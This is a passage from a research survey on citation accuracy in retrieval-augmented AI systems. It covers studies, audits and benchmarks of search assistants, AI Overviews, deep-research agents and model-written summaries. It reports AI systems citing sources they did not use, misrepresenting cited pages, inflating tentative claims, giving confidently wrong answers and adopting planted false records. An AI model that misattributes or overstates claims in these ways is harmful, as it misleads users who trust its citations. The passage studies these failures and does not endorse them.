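| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
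| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

The rate tends to rise with model size within the Qwen family, though the middle sizes barely differ. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also had a rate of 4.5% on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, and 2.4% on QAMPARI, which asks for lists. Those two figures rest on only four and three claims respectively, so they show little more than that the behaviour occurs there too.

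The four largest models cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they had made from memory, about as often as they did for their other claims. A citation therefore did not show whether a claim came from memory.

The rates depend heavily on how far the false date is from the true one. The table uses dates moved by 18 to 40 years. When the researchers moved them by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Moving them by more than a century raised the rates to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model that ignores a passage with an impossible date is arguably behaving well, so Abbas and colleagues suggest reading the measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. The small changes most closely resemble the case that matters in practice, a document with a plausible update.

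In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the false date and the true one and included a warning that the source might be wrong. The table counts these answers as coming from the passages because they contain the substituted value. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Readers would probably prefer such an answer to one that silently corrected or repeated the error.

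An early version of the test greatly overstated the problem. The researchers had edited the body of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". After they edited the titles too and dropped questions that contained the number, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

These results don't contradict the 57% from Command-R+, because the two experiments measure different things. Wallat and colleagues counted citations to documents that offered no evidence, wherever the answer came from, while Abbas and colleagues counted answers that stayed the same when the evidence changed. The figure from Abbas and colleagues is the better guide to how often a model ignores a corrected document, at least for dates and other numbers in open models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest they tested.

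### Why nobody can yet flag these claims reliably

Editing the passages and asking again is too slow to do for every answer, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a faster way to identify claims that came from the model's memory. Their best method compares the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. If the passages barely change the probabilities, the number was probably already in the model's memory. Averaged over the six models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. But the researchers had specified which number to examine. When the method had to scan every number in the answer, its score on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 0.76 to 0.67.

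Because most claims do come from the passages, even a decent detector produces many false alarms. Flagging a claim as "from memory" is worthwhile only if

precision > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

Precision is the share of flagged claims that really came from memory, and *c* is how many times worse it is to miss such a claim than to raise a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, precision has to exceed 0.5, and it never rose above 0.45. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.25. Counting each miss as three false alarms, flagging would reduce the weighted error total by 32% for the 14-billion Qwen model but by less than 8% for each of the others. The researchers conclude that the detector is not accurate enough to act on.

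A model can have a fact in memory and still take it from the passage. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of those. The detector identifies what the model could have said unaided, not what it relied on.

The researchers also tested entailment models, the support checkers described in the previous section, and these did about as well as guessing. The edited passages no longer contained the remembered number, so the experiment shows that these checkers fail to detect a changed date. This is a more basic fault than the one the researchers describe, which is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, so a support check passes. Their argument is sound for ordinary use, but it can't explain this result.

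### Taking one passage away

A widely used way to find out which passage mattered is the **leave-one-out** test. It removes one passage and measures how far the probability of the answer moves. For a question *q*, a retrieved set *D* and a statement *s*, the score of a passage *d* is

LOO(*d*) = log p(*s* | *q*, *D*) − log p(*s* | *q*, *D* without *d*)

A high score means the model would have been much less likely to write the statement without that passage. Like the SelfCite score, the score is unreliable when another passage contains the same fact.

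Suppose a shop's product page also gives the Norvane's water use, and the model assigns these invented probabilities to writing "9 litres":

| Passages with the figure in the input | Probability of "9 litres" |
|---|---|
| Manual and shop page | 0.95 |
| Manual only | 0.94 |
| Shop page only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

With only the manual in the input, the manual's score is log(0.94 ÷ 0.10), or 2.24 in natural logarithms. When the shop page is added, the manual's score falls to log(0.95 ÷ 0.94), or about 0.01, and the shop page gets the same score. Each passage then looks irrelevant, although removing both would make the answer unlikely. If the model had already learned the figure in training, the probability might stay high even with both passages removed.

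Abbas and colleagues found that leave-one-out only weakly separated remembered claims from the rest, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67 depending on the model. They point out that replacing the number in a passage forces the model to choose between two values, while removing the passage only takes away support.

Documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In MMDocRAG, a benchmark that gives the model 15 candidate excerpts per question, 102 of 196 questions involved a fact that two or more excerpts each established on their own. In a second benchmark, about one question in five had a copy of the fact outside the location listed as the evidence. One report, for example, gave the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections (92%) in a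 chart and in the text on both page 7 and page 34. A language model labelled the copies, and two people who rechecked a sample found that it sometimes marked false copies but more often missed real ones.

Yuan and colleagues then measured how copies affect a removal test. They selected facts with copies, put all the copies in the input, and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They first covered the location listed by the benchmark, then every location they had found.

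| Model | Correct answers | Still correct, listed location hidden | Still correct, all locations hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was masked but became wrong when every copy of the fact was masked. Anyone who masked only the listed location would have wrongly concluded that these answers did not depend on the document. The samples are small. Some facts also remained visible in a figure or logo after masking, so the effect is probably larger than measured.

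Running more removals does not fully solve the problem. ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of text to estimate each block's contribution, divided the credit among the copies, so the listed block got about a third of the score it would get for a fact stated once. Hiding every copy at once shows whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document, but, as Yuan and colleagues stress, no pattern of hiding can show which copy the model read. An experimenter could put a different number in each copy to force a choice, but the model might handle conflicting copies differently from matching ones.

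### When support is enough

For many readers, it doesn't matter much whether the model used the source it cites. Somebody who wants to know how much water a dishwasher uses can check the figure in the manual, which is equally good evidence either way. People also cite this way when they look up a reference for something they already know. Abbas and colleagues borrow two terms to separate the purposes of attribution. Corroborative attribution gives the reader a source that backs the claim, and contributive attribution identifies the source that produced it.

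When a document repeats the same information, the case for accepting any citation that supports the claim is stronger. If a report gives the same figure in four places, a reader can check it equally well in any of them, and marking a system down for citing page 34 because the benchmark lists page 7 would be odd. Yuan and colleagues found that 11% of the citations MMDocRAG counted as wrong pointed to a valid copy. Giving credit for copies moved one system from 20th place to 4th among 91.

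Abbas and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they write that a passage lacks confirmatory power if it did not produce the claim. How well a page confirms a claim depends on what is on the page and how its author found it out, not on how the model arrived at the claim.

The argument for support depends, though, on the reader opening the page and being able to judge it. In law or medicine, where sources can be long and technical, a reader may take the citation as a sign that the system used the source. Wallat and colleagues cite evidence that misleading explanations can raise people's trust, but note that nobody has yet properly tested whether misleading citations do the same.

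A model that already has an answer and looks for a passage to match it can also pass over a retrieved document that disagrees, so a reader who checks the citation will find only support for the answer.

Support is also much easier to check from outside than use is, because an auditor needs only the answer and the cited page. Leave-one-out and the detector in *Cited but Unused* need the model's probabilities, which closed commercial models generally don't expose. An auditor also can't test for use by editing the web pages that a search assistant retrieves.

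## What audits of search assistants have found

Since 2023, several groups have checked on a large scale whether the pages that search assistants cite support the assistants' answers. Their results differ widely. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that the cited pages did not support 11% of claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cited but Not Verified* a failure rate of 61% for one of the models they tested. The two groups tested different systems, but much of the gap comes from what they counted and how strictly they judged it.

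### Audits from 2023 to 2025

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that needed evidence, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

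YouChat's citations supported only 11.1% of its sentences, while the other three systems averaged 65%. Yet annotators rated YouChat highest for fluency and usefulness, and rated Bing Chat lowest, although it had the best citation precision (89.5%). Liu and colleagues suggest that systems that copy or closely paraphrase their sources get better citation scores but read less well.

In a typical example of a citation that almost supports its claim, one answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and cited a NASA page. According to that page, researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, but other telescopes had already confirmed exoplanets.

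Most answers had a single annotator. In a sample of 250 that three people judged, pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time. The bigger limitation now is that the figures describe products from early 2023.

Two years later the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a different kind of test, which Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar describe in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). They gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were ChatGPT Search, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini, and two versions each of Perplexity and Grok. The test used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, which made 1,600 queries across the eight tools. The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

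The tools generally gave wrong or speculative answers when they could have declined, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some links were fabricated, and others led to syndicated or copied versions of the article. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation. The test measures how well a tool can trace a text to its publisher, but few people use an assistant for that, and the results can't be used to estimate how often a cited page supports the answer to an ordinary question.

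SourceCheckup (2025) examined whether sources supported medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, reports that a working link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the answer, even for models that used retrieval. It adds that many patients lack the time, database access or medical knowledge to check for themselves.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, published a much larger study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each broadcaster used the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", and some added questions about local news.

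The journalists found at least one significant issue, one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20% (EBU, 2025). ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

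The 31% covers more than misattribution. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, lists 14 kinds of sourcing fault, and only one of them is a source that doesn't contain or support the claim. Others include giving no sources, relying on out-of-date or partisan ones, and crediting a syndicated story to the wrong outlet. The toolkit also gives clear cases of misrepresentation. ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope while citing a source that reported he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian news site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not.

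The judges in this study had a stake in its findings because they worked for news organisations whose material the assistants use. The foreword to the full report by the EBU and BBC calls for publishers to have more control over that use. This doesn't make their judgements wrong, and journalists are well placed to spot errors in news. But "significant issue" is a broad category that depends on editorial judgement, so another group of judges might well have reached a different total.

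### Two tests of Google's AI Overviews

Oumi, a start-up that builds AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. The Indian Express reported that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of difficult factual questions. The share of overviews with the right answer rose from 85% to 91%.

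Support for the answers appeared to get worse, with the share reported as unsupported rising from 37% to 56%. Press reports disagree about what these are percentages of. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives them as shares of the correct answers, whereas Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, gives them as shares of searches. Oumi's own account, by Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, has the full breakdown for the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably collect both the overview and its citations in both rounds.

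| Overviews for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right answer, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

The two figures are shares of all the overviews in a small set. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. A rise this large in 158 questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but those questions are less than 4% of the total, and Oumi selected them by whether it could collect the data. An overview also fails if it contains a single unsupported claim, so if Gemini 3 writes longer overviews, more of them would fail even if the share of unsupported claims stayed the same. Webb doesn't compare the shares of unsupported claims, which would settle this.

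The results for Gemini 3 alone come from a larger sample. Of 1,609 overviews, 39% had the right answer and support for every claim, and another 52% had the right answer but at least one unsupported claim. The sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in these overviews.

Google citations often link to a particular fragment of a page, and Oumi gave its judge only these fragments and the pages' titles and addresses. A claim therefore failed if its evidence was elsewhere on the page, even though a reader who opened the page could have found it. The judge was HallOumi++, an unreleased model of Oumi's own, and Oumi reports checking only 25 accurate overviews by hand. Oumi sells tools for building such models, so it benefits from publicity for them.

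Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for, and said it prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. Errors in the answer key would affect only the accuracy figures, because Oumi judged support by comparing the overview with its sources. The objection that the questions do not resemble real searches is stronger and applies to both the accuracy and support figures.

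The same caution applies even more to the estimate of 57 million wrong answers an hour that followed in the press. That estimate is based on five trillion searches a year and the assumption that a tenth of them return a wrong overview. But Google showed an overview in only 13.7% of the searches that Xu and colleagues ran. At that rate, the estimate falls to about 8 million an hour, which is still based on the assumption that people ask questions as hard as those in SimpleQA.

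Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google in the United States, each in a fresh browser with no search history. Google showed an AI overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the rest.

Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, then split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each claim with the full text of all the pages that its overview cited.

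| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page also reports |
| Vaguely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m.; a cited page gives that time for 2025 |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024; one cited page gives 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the cited pages describe a flyby |
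| Absent | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella; no cited page mentions AXS |

The last three rows add up to the 11%. Most overviews contained few or no such claims. The cited pages supported 93% of the claims in the median overview and every claim in 41.9% of overviews. In 2.7% of overviews, more than half the claims lacked support.

Two students, one of them the paper's first author, checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too lenient. The students also found that the model missed about 17% of the facts when it split a sample of overviews into claims.

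The 11% rate could be too high. The researchers did not collect pages from social and video sites, which account for 14% of the references, so they counted a claim as absent if its evidence was in a YouTube video. If every failed claim that might have had its evidence on such a site did have it there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather questions also inflated the overall rate, because forecast pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. This is why only 48% of climate claims passed, compared with 95% in health and 94% in politics.

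WashU (2026), the university's summary, therefore treats the 11% as an upper limit. That is reasonable for the test that Xu and colleagues applied, but the test was lenient. A claim passed if any of the overview's references supported it, and the median overview had eight, so a sentence could link to the wrong page and still pass. The Oscars example passed with evidence from the wrong year. A reader who clicked only the link beside each sentence could well find more failures than the paper reports.

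Google has said that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate in the ways that other language-model products might. An audit of AI Overviews had better results than many other audits, but it found 2,609 claims that contradicted a page cited in the same overview.

### Whether the source suits the question

A page can support a claim and still be a poor source for it, as when an answer about a drug's side effects relies on a personal blog. Xu and colleagues gave each website a general credibility score between 0 and 1. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, which was higher than the 0.61 average for the whole first page of search results but slightly lower than the score for the top three results. Xu and colleagues also report that how credible a source was had little relation to how accurately overviews represented it.

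Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, judged whether each source suited the particular question. Their dataset, CITETRACE, takes 400 questions from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities on subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. They chose communities where expertise matters and companies have something to sell. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answered all 11,200 questions with web search, and the researchers could evaluate 761,495 of the citations.

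GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each citation in three ways, with scores from 1 to 5 and anything below 3 counting as a failure:

- **Fidelity** is how accurately the sentence reflects the page. 30.6% of citations failed.
- **Suitability** is whether that type of source is credible enough for the subject. 27.1% failed.
- **Purpose** is whether the page's aim fits what the user wanted to know. A page written to sell something is a poor fit for a factual question. 5.1% failed.

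The model's labels agreed well with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88 on samples of 200.

Models that did well on one measure did not always do well on another. GPT-5 had a suitability failure rate of 8.0%, because 42% of its citations went to official institutions, but its fidelity failure rate was 42.3%. Claude Haiku had the lowest fidelity failure rate, at 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that no model avoids. These two models fit that description, but results from ten models from five companies can't show that using better sources necessarily makes a model less accurate.

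The suitability score depends only on the type of source and the subject, so a specialist's careful medical blog post fails along with every other medical blog, while a health agency's page passes even if it is out of date. The score does catch unsuitable sources that the other audits miss, because a support checker gives full marks to a blog post that fully supports a medical claim.

Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58% of the web addresses, mainly because forums block automated visitors. They argue that their failure rates are therefore lower bounds, since forums are the sources most likely to cause problems. This reasoning makes sense for suitability but not for fidelity, because a model can summarise a forum post as accurately as a government report.

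### Deep research reports

Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers reported factual accuracy of 39% to 77% for deep research, which may become the figure that press and research papers quote most on the subject. They tested a research agent they had built themselves, not the products that AI companies sell, and ran it with 14 different models on questions from two collections, including DRBench. Their software paired each sentence of a report with its citation and opened the cited page. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

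For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The share of pages that supported the claim was much lower, ranging from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who opens a link and finds a page on the right subject may wrongly assume that it supports the claim.

Some features of the method probably lower these scores. If a paragraph ends with a citation, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also failed claims when it was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues do not name the judge, which they calibrated on 50 to 100 examples. The number of questions behind the results is also unclear. The paper gives 130, but success rates of 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7% are impossible with that number, while all the reported success rates would fit 30.

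The researchers also varied how much searching the agent could do. With at most two tool calls (searches or similar actions), the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150 calls, the figures were 17% and 58%. The "42%" decline in the abstract is the average of these two drops in percentage points. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which source contained what as they collect more material.

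If confirmed, this finding would be important because deep research agents depend on long searches, but the evidence is still thin. The paper doesn't state how many citations each setting produced, and some of the Claude percentages seem to come from very small samples (61.2% and 98.0%, for example, match 30 and 48 out of 49). Results from Seo and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for shorter answers. As the number of citations in a response grew, the share that misrepresented their source fell from 35% to 28%.

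Other tests of deep research have produced higher scores. Rao and colleagues report that accuracy on DRBench's own citation test ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research product to 94% for Claude with search. *ReportBench* (2025), which uses academic survey topics, found a citation match rate of 79% for OpenAI's product but only 31% for o3 used outside it. OpenAI has disclosed that o3 powers its deep research product, so the difference must come largely from the system around the model or from further training. *ReportBench* suggests an additional writing stage as an explanation.

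*DeepResearchEval* (2026) reports scores from 59% for Perplexity's product to 77% for Gemini's. The range looks similar to that of Onweller and colleagues, but it measures something different: whether a report's statements are true, regardless of the sources it cites for them.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table compares six of the audits, with every result expressed as a failure rate.

| Audit | Systems and questions | Judge | What counts as a failure | Rate |
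|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4 assistants, varied questions, 2023 | People | A sentence without full support from its own citations | 48.5% |
| EBU | 4 assistants, news, 2025 | Journalists | An answer with a serious sourcing problem | 31% |
| Webb | AI Overviews, hard factual questions, 2026 | Oumi's model | A claim that the cited fragments don't support | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches, 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | A claim that the cited pages omit, contradict or disagree on | 11% |
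| Seo and colleagues | 10 models with search, expert forums, 2026 | GPT-4o mini | A citation that misrepresents its page | 30.6% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 closed models in one research agent, 2026 | Unnamed model | A sentence and citation that don't match on the facts | 23–61% |

The failure rate depends heavily on the unit counted, as the answer about the Norvane 200 shows. With the lenient judge, who overlooks "many users", one of the four citations fails (25%), and so does one of the three sentences (33%). If Onweller and colleagues' software applied the last [6] to the uncited sentence about the door seal, two of the five sentence-citation pairs would fail (40%). If the unit is the whole answer, the failure rate is 100%.

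In the two tests of AI Overviews, 33% of claims failed in Oumi's set and 11% in Xu and colleagues', but the shares of overviews with at least one failed claim were similar. Xu and colleagues found that share to be 58%. In Oumi's larger set it must be between 52% and 61%, depending on how many of the wrong answers also lacked support. The rates per claim differ more because Oumi's overviews contained about three claims each and Xu and colleagues' about 13, so a single failed claim is a much larger share of an overview's claims in Oumi's set.

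Judges also read different amounts of text. Oumi's judge read fragments, while those of Seo and colleagues and Onweller and colleagues read one cited page at a time. Xu and colleagues' judge could use evidence from any page in the list. The Amazon study of citation repair found that models often cite the wrong page when they have the right one. An auditor who accepts evidence from the whole list will miss such errors whenever the right page is also on it.

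Support also varied with the kind of question. Liu and colleagues found full support for 63% of sentences when the question had a short factual answer on Wikipedia, but only 44% for the All Souls essay topics, which few web pages answer directly. Half of the searches in the Washington University audit were about sport, where many questions have a simple answer that dozens of pages repeat.

In tests by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored from 17% to 79% depending on how long it searched. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst closed models in their main test, so a figure for GPT-5.4 means little without a description of the system it ran in.

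### Whether citations are getting better

Citations may have improved enormously, but we can't tell by comparing the 51.5% from 2023 with the 89% from 2026, because the later study used a looser standard. Liu and colleagues required each sentence's own citations to support it in full and counted an uncited sentence as a failure, while Xu and colleagues accepted vague support from any page in the list.

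Only two of these projects repeated a test with roughly the same method. One is the news study, which followed a BBC study of February 2025. ASIS reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC study to 37%. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the later study, since the overall figure there was 45%. The measure includes factual errors and missing context, so the improvement may not have come from better citations.

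In Oumi's test, accuracy rose between October and February, but support from the linked fragments fell. Both results can be right, because a newer model may know more answers from its training, or infer them better from partial evidence, and still add details that the fragments don't contain. The test covered only 158 questions and one change of model, so the result is a reason to repeat it on a larger set.

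Nobody has established how these rates compare with human writing. Liu, Xu, Webb, Onweller and their colleagues scored only machine-written text. The EBU and BBC conclude that the answers fall short of high-quality journalism, but they compare them with an editorial standard, not a measured error rate for published news. People also cite pages they remember imperfectly, and an encyclopedia article or a consultant's report would surely lose some points if someone split it into claims and checked each against its references. An auditor could measure the difference by giving human writers the same questions and pages and scoring their answers with the same judge.

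## How tentative and disputed findings become firm statements

A page can be about the right subject and contain most of what a sentence says, yet not support a claim that strong. The owner of the Norvane 200 wrote "Mine leaked once after I moved house", and the assistant wrote that the machine "leaks". An auditor who scores support as yes or no has to mark that sentence as supported or unsupported, even though the page partly supports it. The strength of a claim has several parts, and a system can inflate any of them without changing the subject, source or link.

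### Five ways to inflate a claim

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate five parts of a claim's strength in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* and build a benchmark, ForceBench, around them. They call it "citation laundering" when a related source makes an overstated claim look justified. The table pairs their examples with versions for the dishwasher.

| Part | Example from ForceBench | Norvane version |
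|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sodium valproate in pregnancy is "associated with" a risk to the child → it "results in" the risk | "Leaked after I moved house" → moving the machine makes it leak |
| Certainty | Men "may have been" more susceptible to a 14th-century plague → they were | "Perhaps the door seal" → the leak comes from the door seal |
| Scope | A trial in children with prolonged seizures → a trial in patients generally | "Mine leaked" → the Norvane 200 leaks |
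| Date | New Jersey had nine casinos "as of 2019" → it currently has nine | "Leaked once" → leaks |
| Number | Each Ebola patient infects "around 1.5 to 2.0" others → exactly 2.0 | "About 9 litres, depending on the programme" → 9 litres |

The door-seal and 9-litre versions use altered passages, since the owner never mentioned a seal and the manual gave a single figure. The other three start from the owner's actual words. "Leaks" overstates the comment in two ways, by extending a claim about one machine to the whole product line and by presenting one past event as a lasting property. The change is only a few letters long, so a reader comparing the answer with the forum comment could easily miss it.

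### Whether automatic checkers notice

ForceBench tests the LLM judges that many audits rely on. Each item has one cited passage and two claims, one that the passage justifies and one that is stronger in a single respect. Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs, considering only what the passage justified, not whether the claims were true. The main test uses 198 of the pairs that passed review.

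A judge fails on a pair if it rates the stronger claim at least as well supported as the accurate one:

violation rate = pairs where score(stronger) ≥ score(accurate) ÷ all pairs

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash as judges. When asked whether the passage supported the claim, the four judges together failed on 47.2% of pairs. When asked whether the passage justified the full strength of the claim, they failed on 24.5%. Listing the five parts in the prompt made no difference. When the prompt directed the judges to irrelevant qualities, such as clear writing, they failed on 50.9%, so the improvement was not just due to more detailed instructions.

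Counting the words that the claim and passage share gave a violation rate of 32.8%, lower than the judges' rate with the ordinary prompt, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. A judge picks from a few labels and often gives both claims the same one, which counts as a violation, while a single changed word can alter the word count. Under the stricter prompt, the published averages imply that in almost all the remaining failures, the judges gave both claims the same verdict or returned nothing usable, rather than scoring the stronger claim higher.

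With the ordinary prompt, the judges noticed inflated causal wording most often and errors in numbers, dates and expressions of doubt less often. The Oscars claim that passed the Washington University audit on evidence from the wrong year is a date error of this kind. Other audits that used LLM judges may also have passed inflated claims, but ForceBench can't show how many, because it uses passages selected so that a small change of wording matters and doesn't measure how often real answers make such changes.

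Some newer evaluations explicitly instruct the judge to preserve a claim's qualifications. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, tells its judge to preserve conditions, scale, dates and qualifications, and to count a claim as only partially supported if the evidence supports just one component of it. ForceBench suggests that such instructions should help but not fully solve the problem.

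### Overgeneralised summaries of research

The best source of evidence that models inflate claims when they write is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). The study compared 4,900 machine-written summaries with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. The ten models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

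They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- A generic statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no indication of how many people it applies to.
- A result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied.
- A recommendation, where the researchers may only have described what they found.

"The Norvane 200 leaks" is both generic and in the present tense. Adding "so avoid it" would complete the set.

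Across all models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in summaries as in the original abstracts. The odds were 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 70B, while summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them.

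Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine-written summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine-written summaries. The comparison included only OpenAI's models and DeepSeek, so it does not show that other models overgeneralise more than experts do.

Prompting ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies increased the number of summaries with a broad conclusion from 65 to 80 out of 100, and the effect was significant across the models tested. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Developers can change this setting, but people using a chat app generally can't.

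The study's measure is a rough guide to error because a present-tense conclusion can be justified, and Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether each one went beyond the original. They also gave the models the text to summarise, with no retrieval. A RAG system may do worse, since it can retrieve a passage without the caveats that follow it in the document. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

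### Why one unopposed claim can sound settled

Suppose the retriever returns only the owner's comment. A careful person would notice that one forum post is weak evidence about a whole product line. A model might still write "leaks" for several reasons, some of which researchers have tested much more thoroughly than others.

The simplest reason a model might state a tentative finding as firm is that nothing in its input disagrees with it. Abbas and colleagues tested something close to this by putting the same false number in every passage, and all six models adopted it in most of the usable answers. A model will therefore often repeat a claim that its input doesn't contradict, even if the claim conflicts with its training. However, the test used numbers and didn't measure whether the models dropped words such as "once" or "may".

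A model might also trust a claim more because a tool, such as a search or a database lookup, returned it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested this with Claude Opus 5. In each conversation, the model had to say which of three colours belonged to an item identified by a meaningless code, or abstain. The experimenter planted a colour, usually a wrong one, which the model could not check.

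| Where the false colour appeared | Times the model gave it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| In an earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| In a tool result | 14 of 24 |
| In a tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |

A repeat four days later again favoured the tool result, by 7 of 24 to 0 of 24. Bronder then ran a fairer comparison, in which the user announced two records in advance and both appeared in the final message, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. The model adopted the false colour from the tool result in 57 of 60 cases and from the ordinary text in 60 of 60. The experiments give no good reason to think that the model defers more to tool output than to ordinary text, but they do show that a single record can be enough for it to adopt a false colour, even when it could abstain. They tested only one model on one artificial task, and following the only available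 record may have been sensible.

RAG systems also usually instruct the model to answer from the retrieved text, which may make it more likely to adopt what the text says. Bronder's last experiment fits this explanation, since adoption was nearly total after the user told the model to inspect both records. But the position of the records and other parts of the prompt also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

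The explanation based on rewards is the least tested. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, cite an argument that standard training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Human preferences could have the same effect, since annotators in the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues found YouChat the most useful despite its poor citations. But the argument concerns guessing and the audit did not look at hedging, so neither establishes that training for complete answers makes a model turn "leaked once" into "leaks".

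### When the question assumes too much

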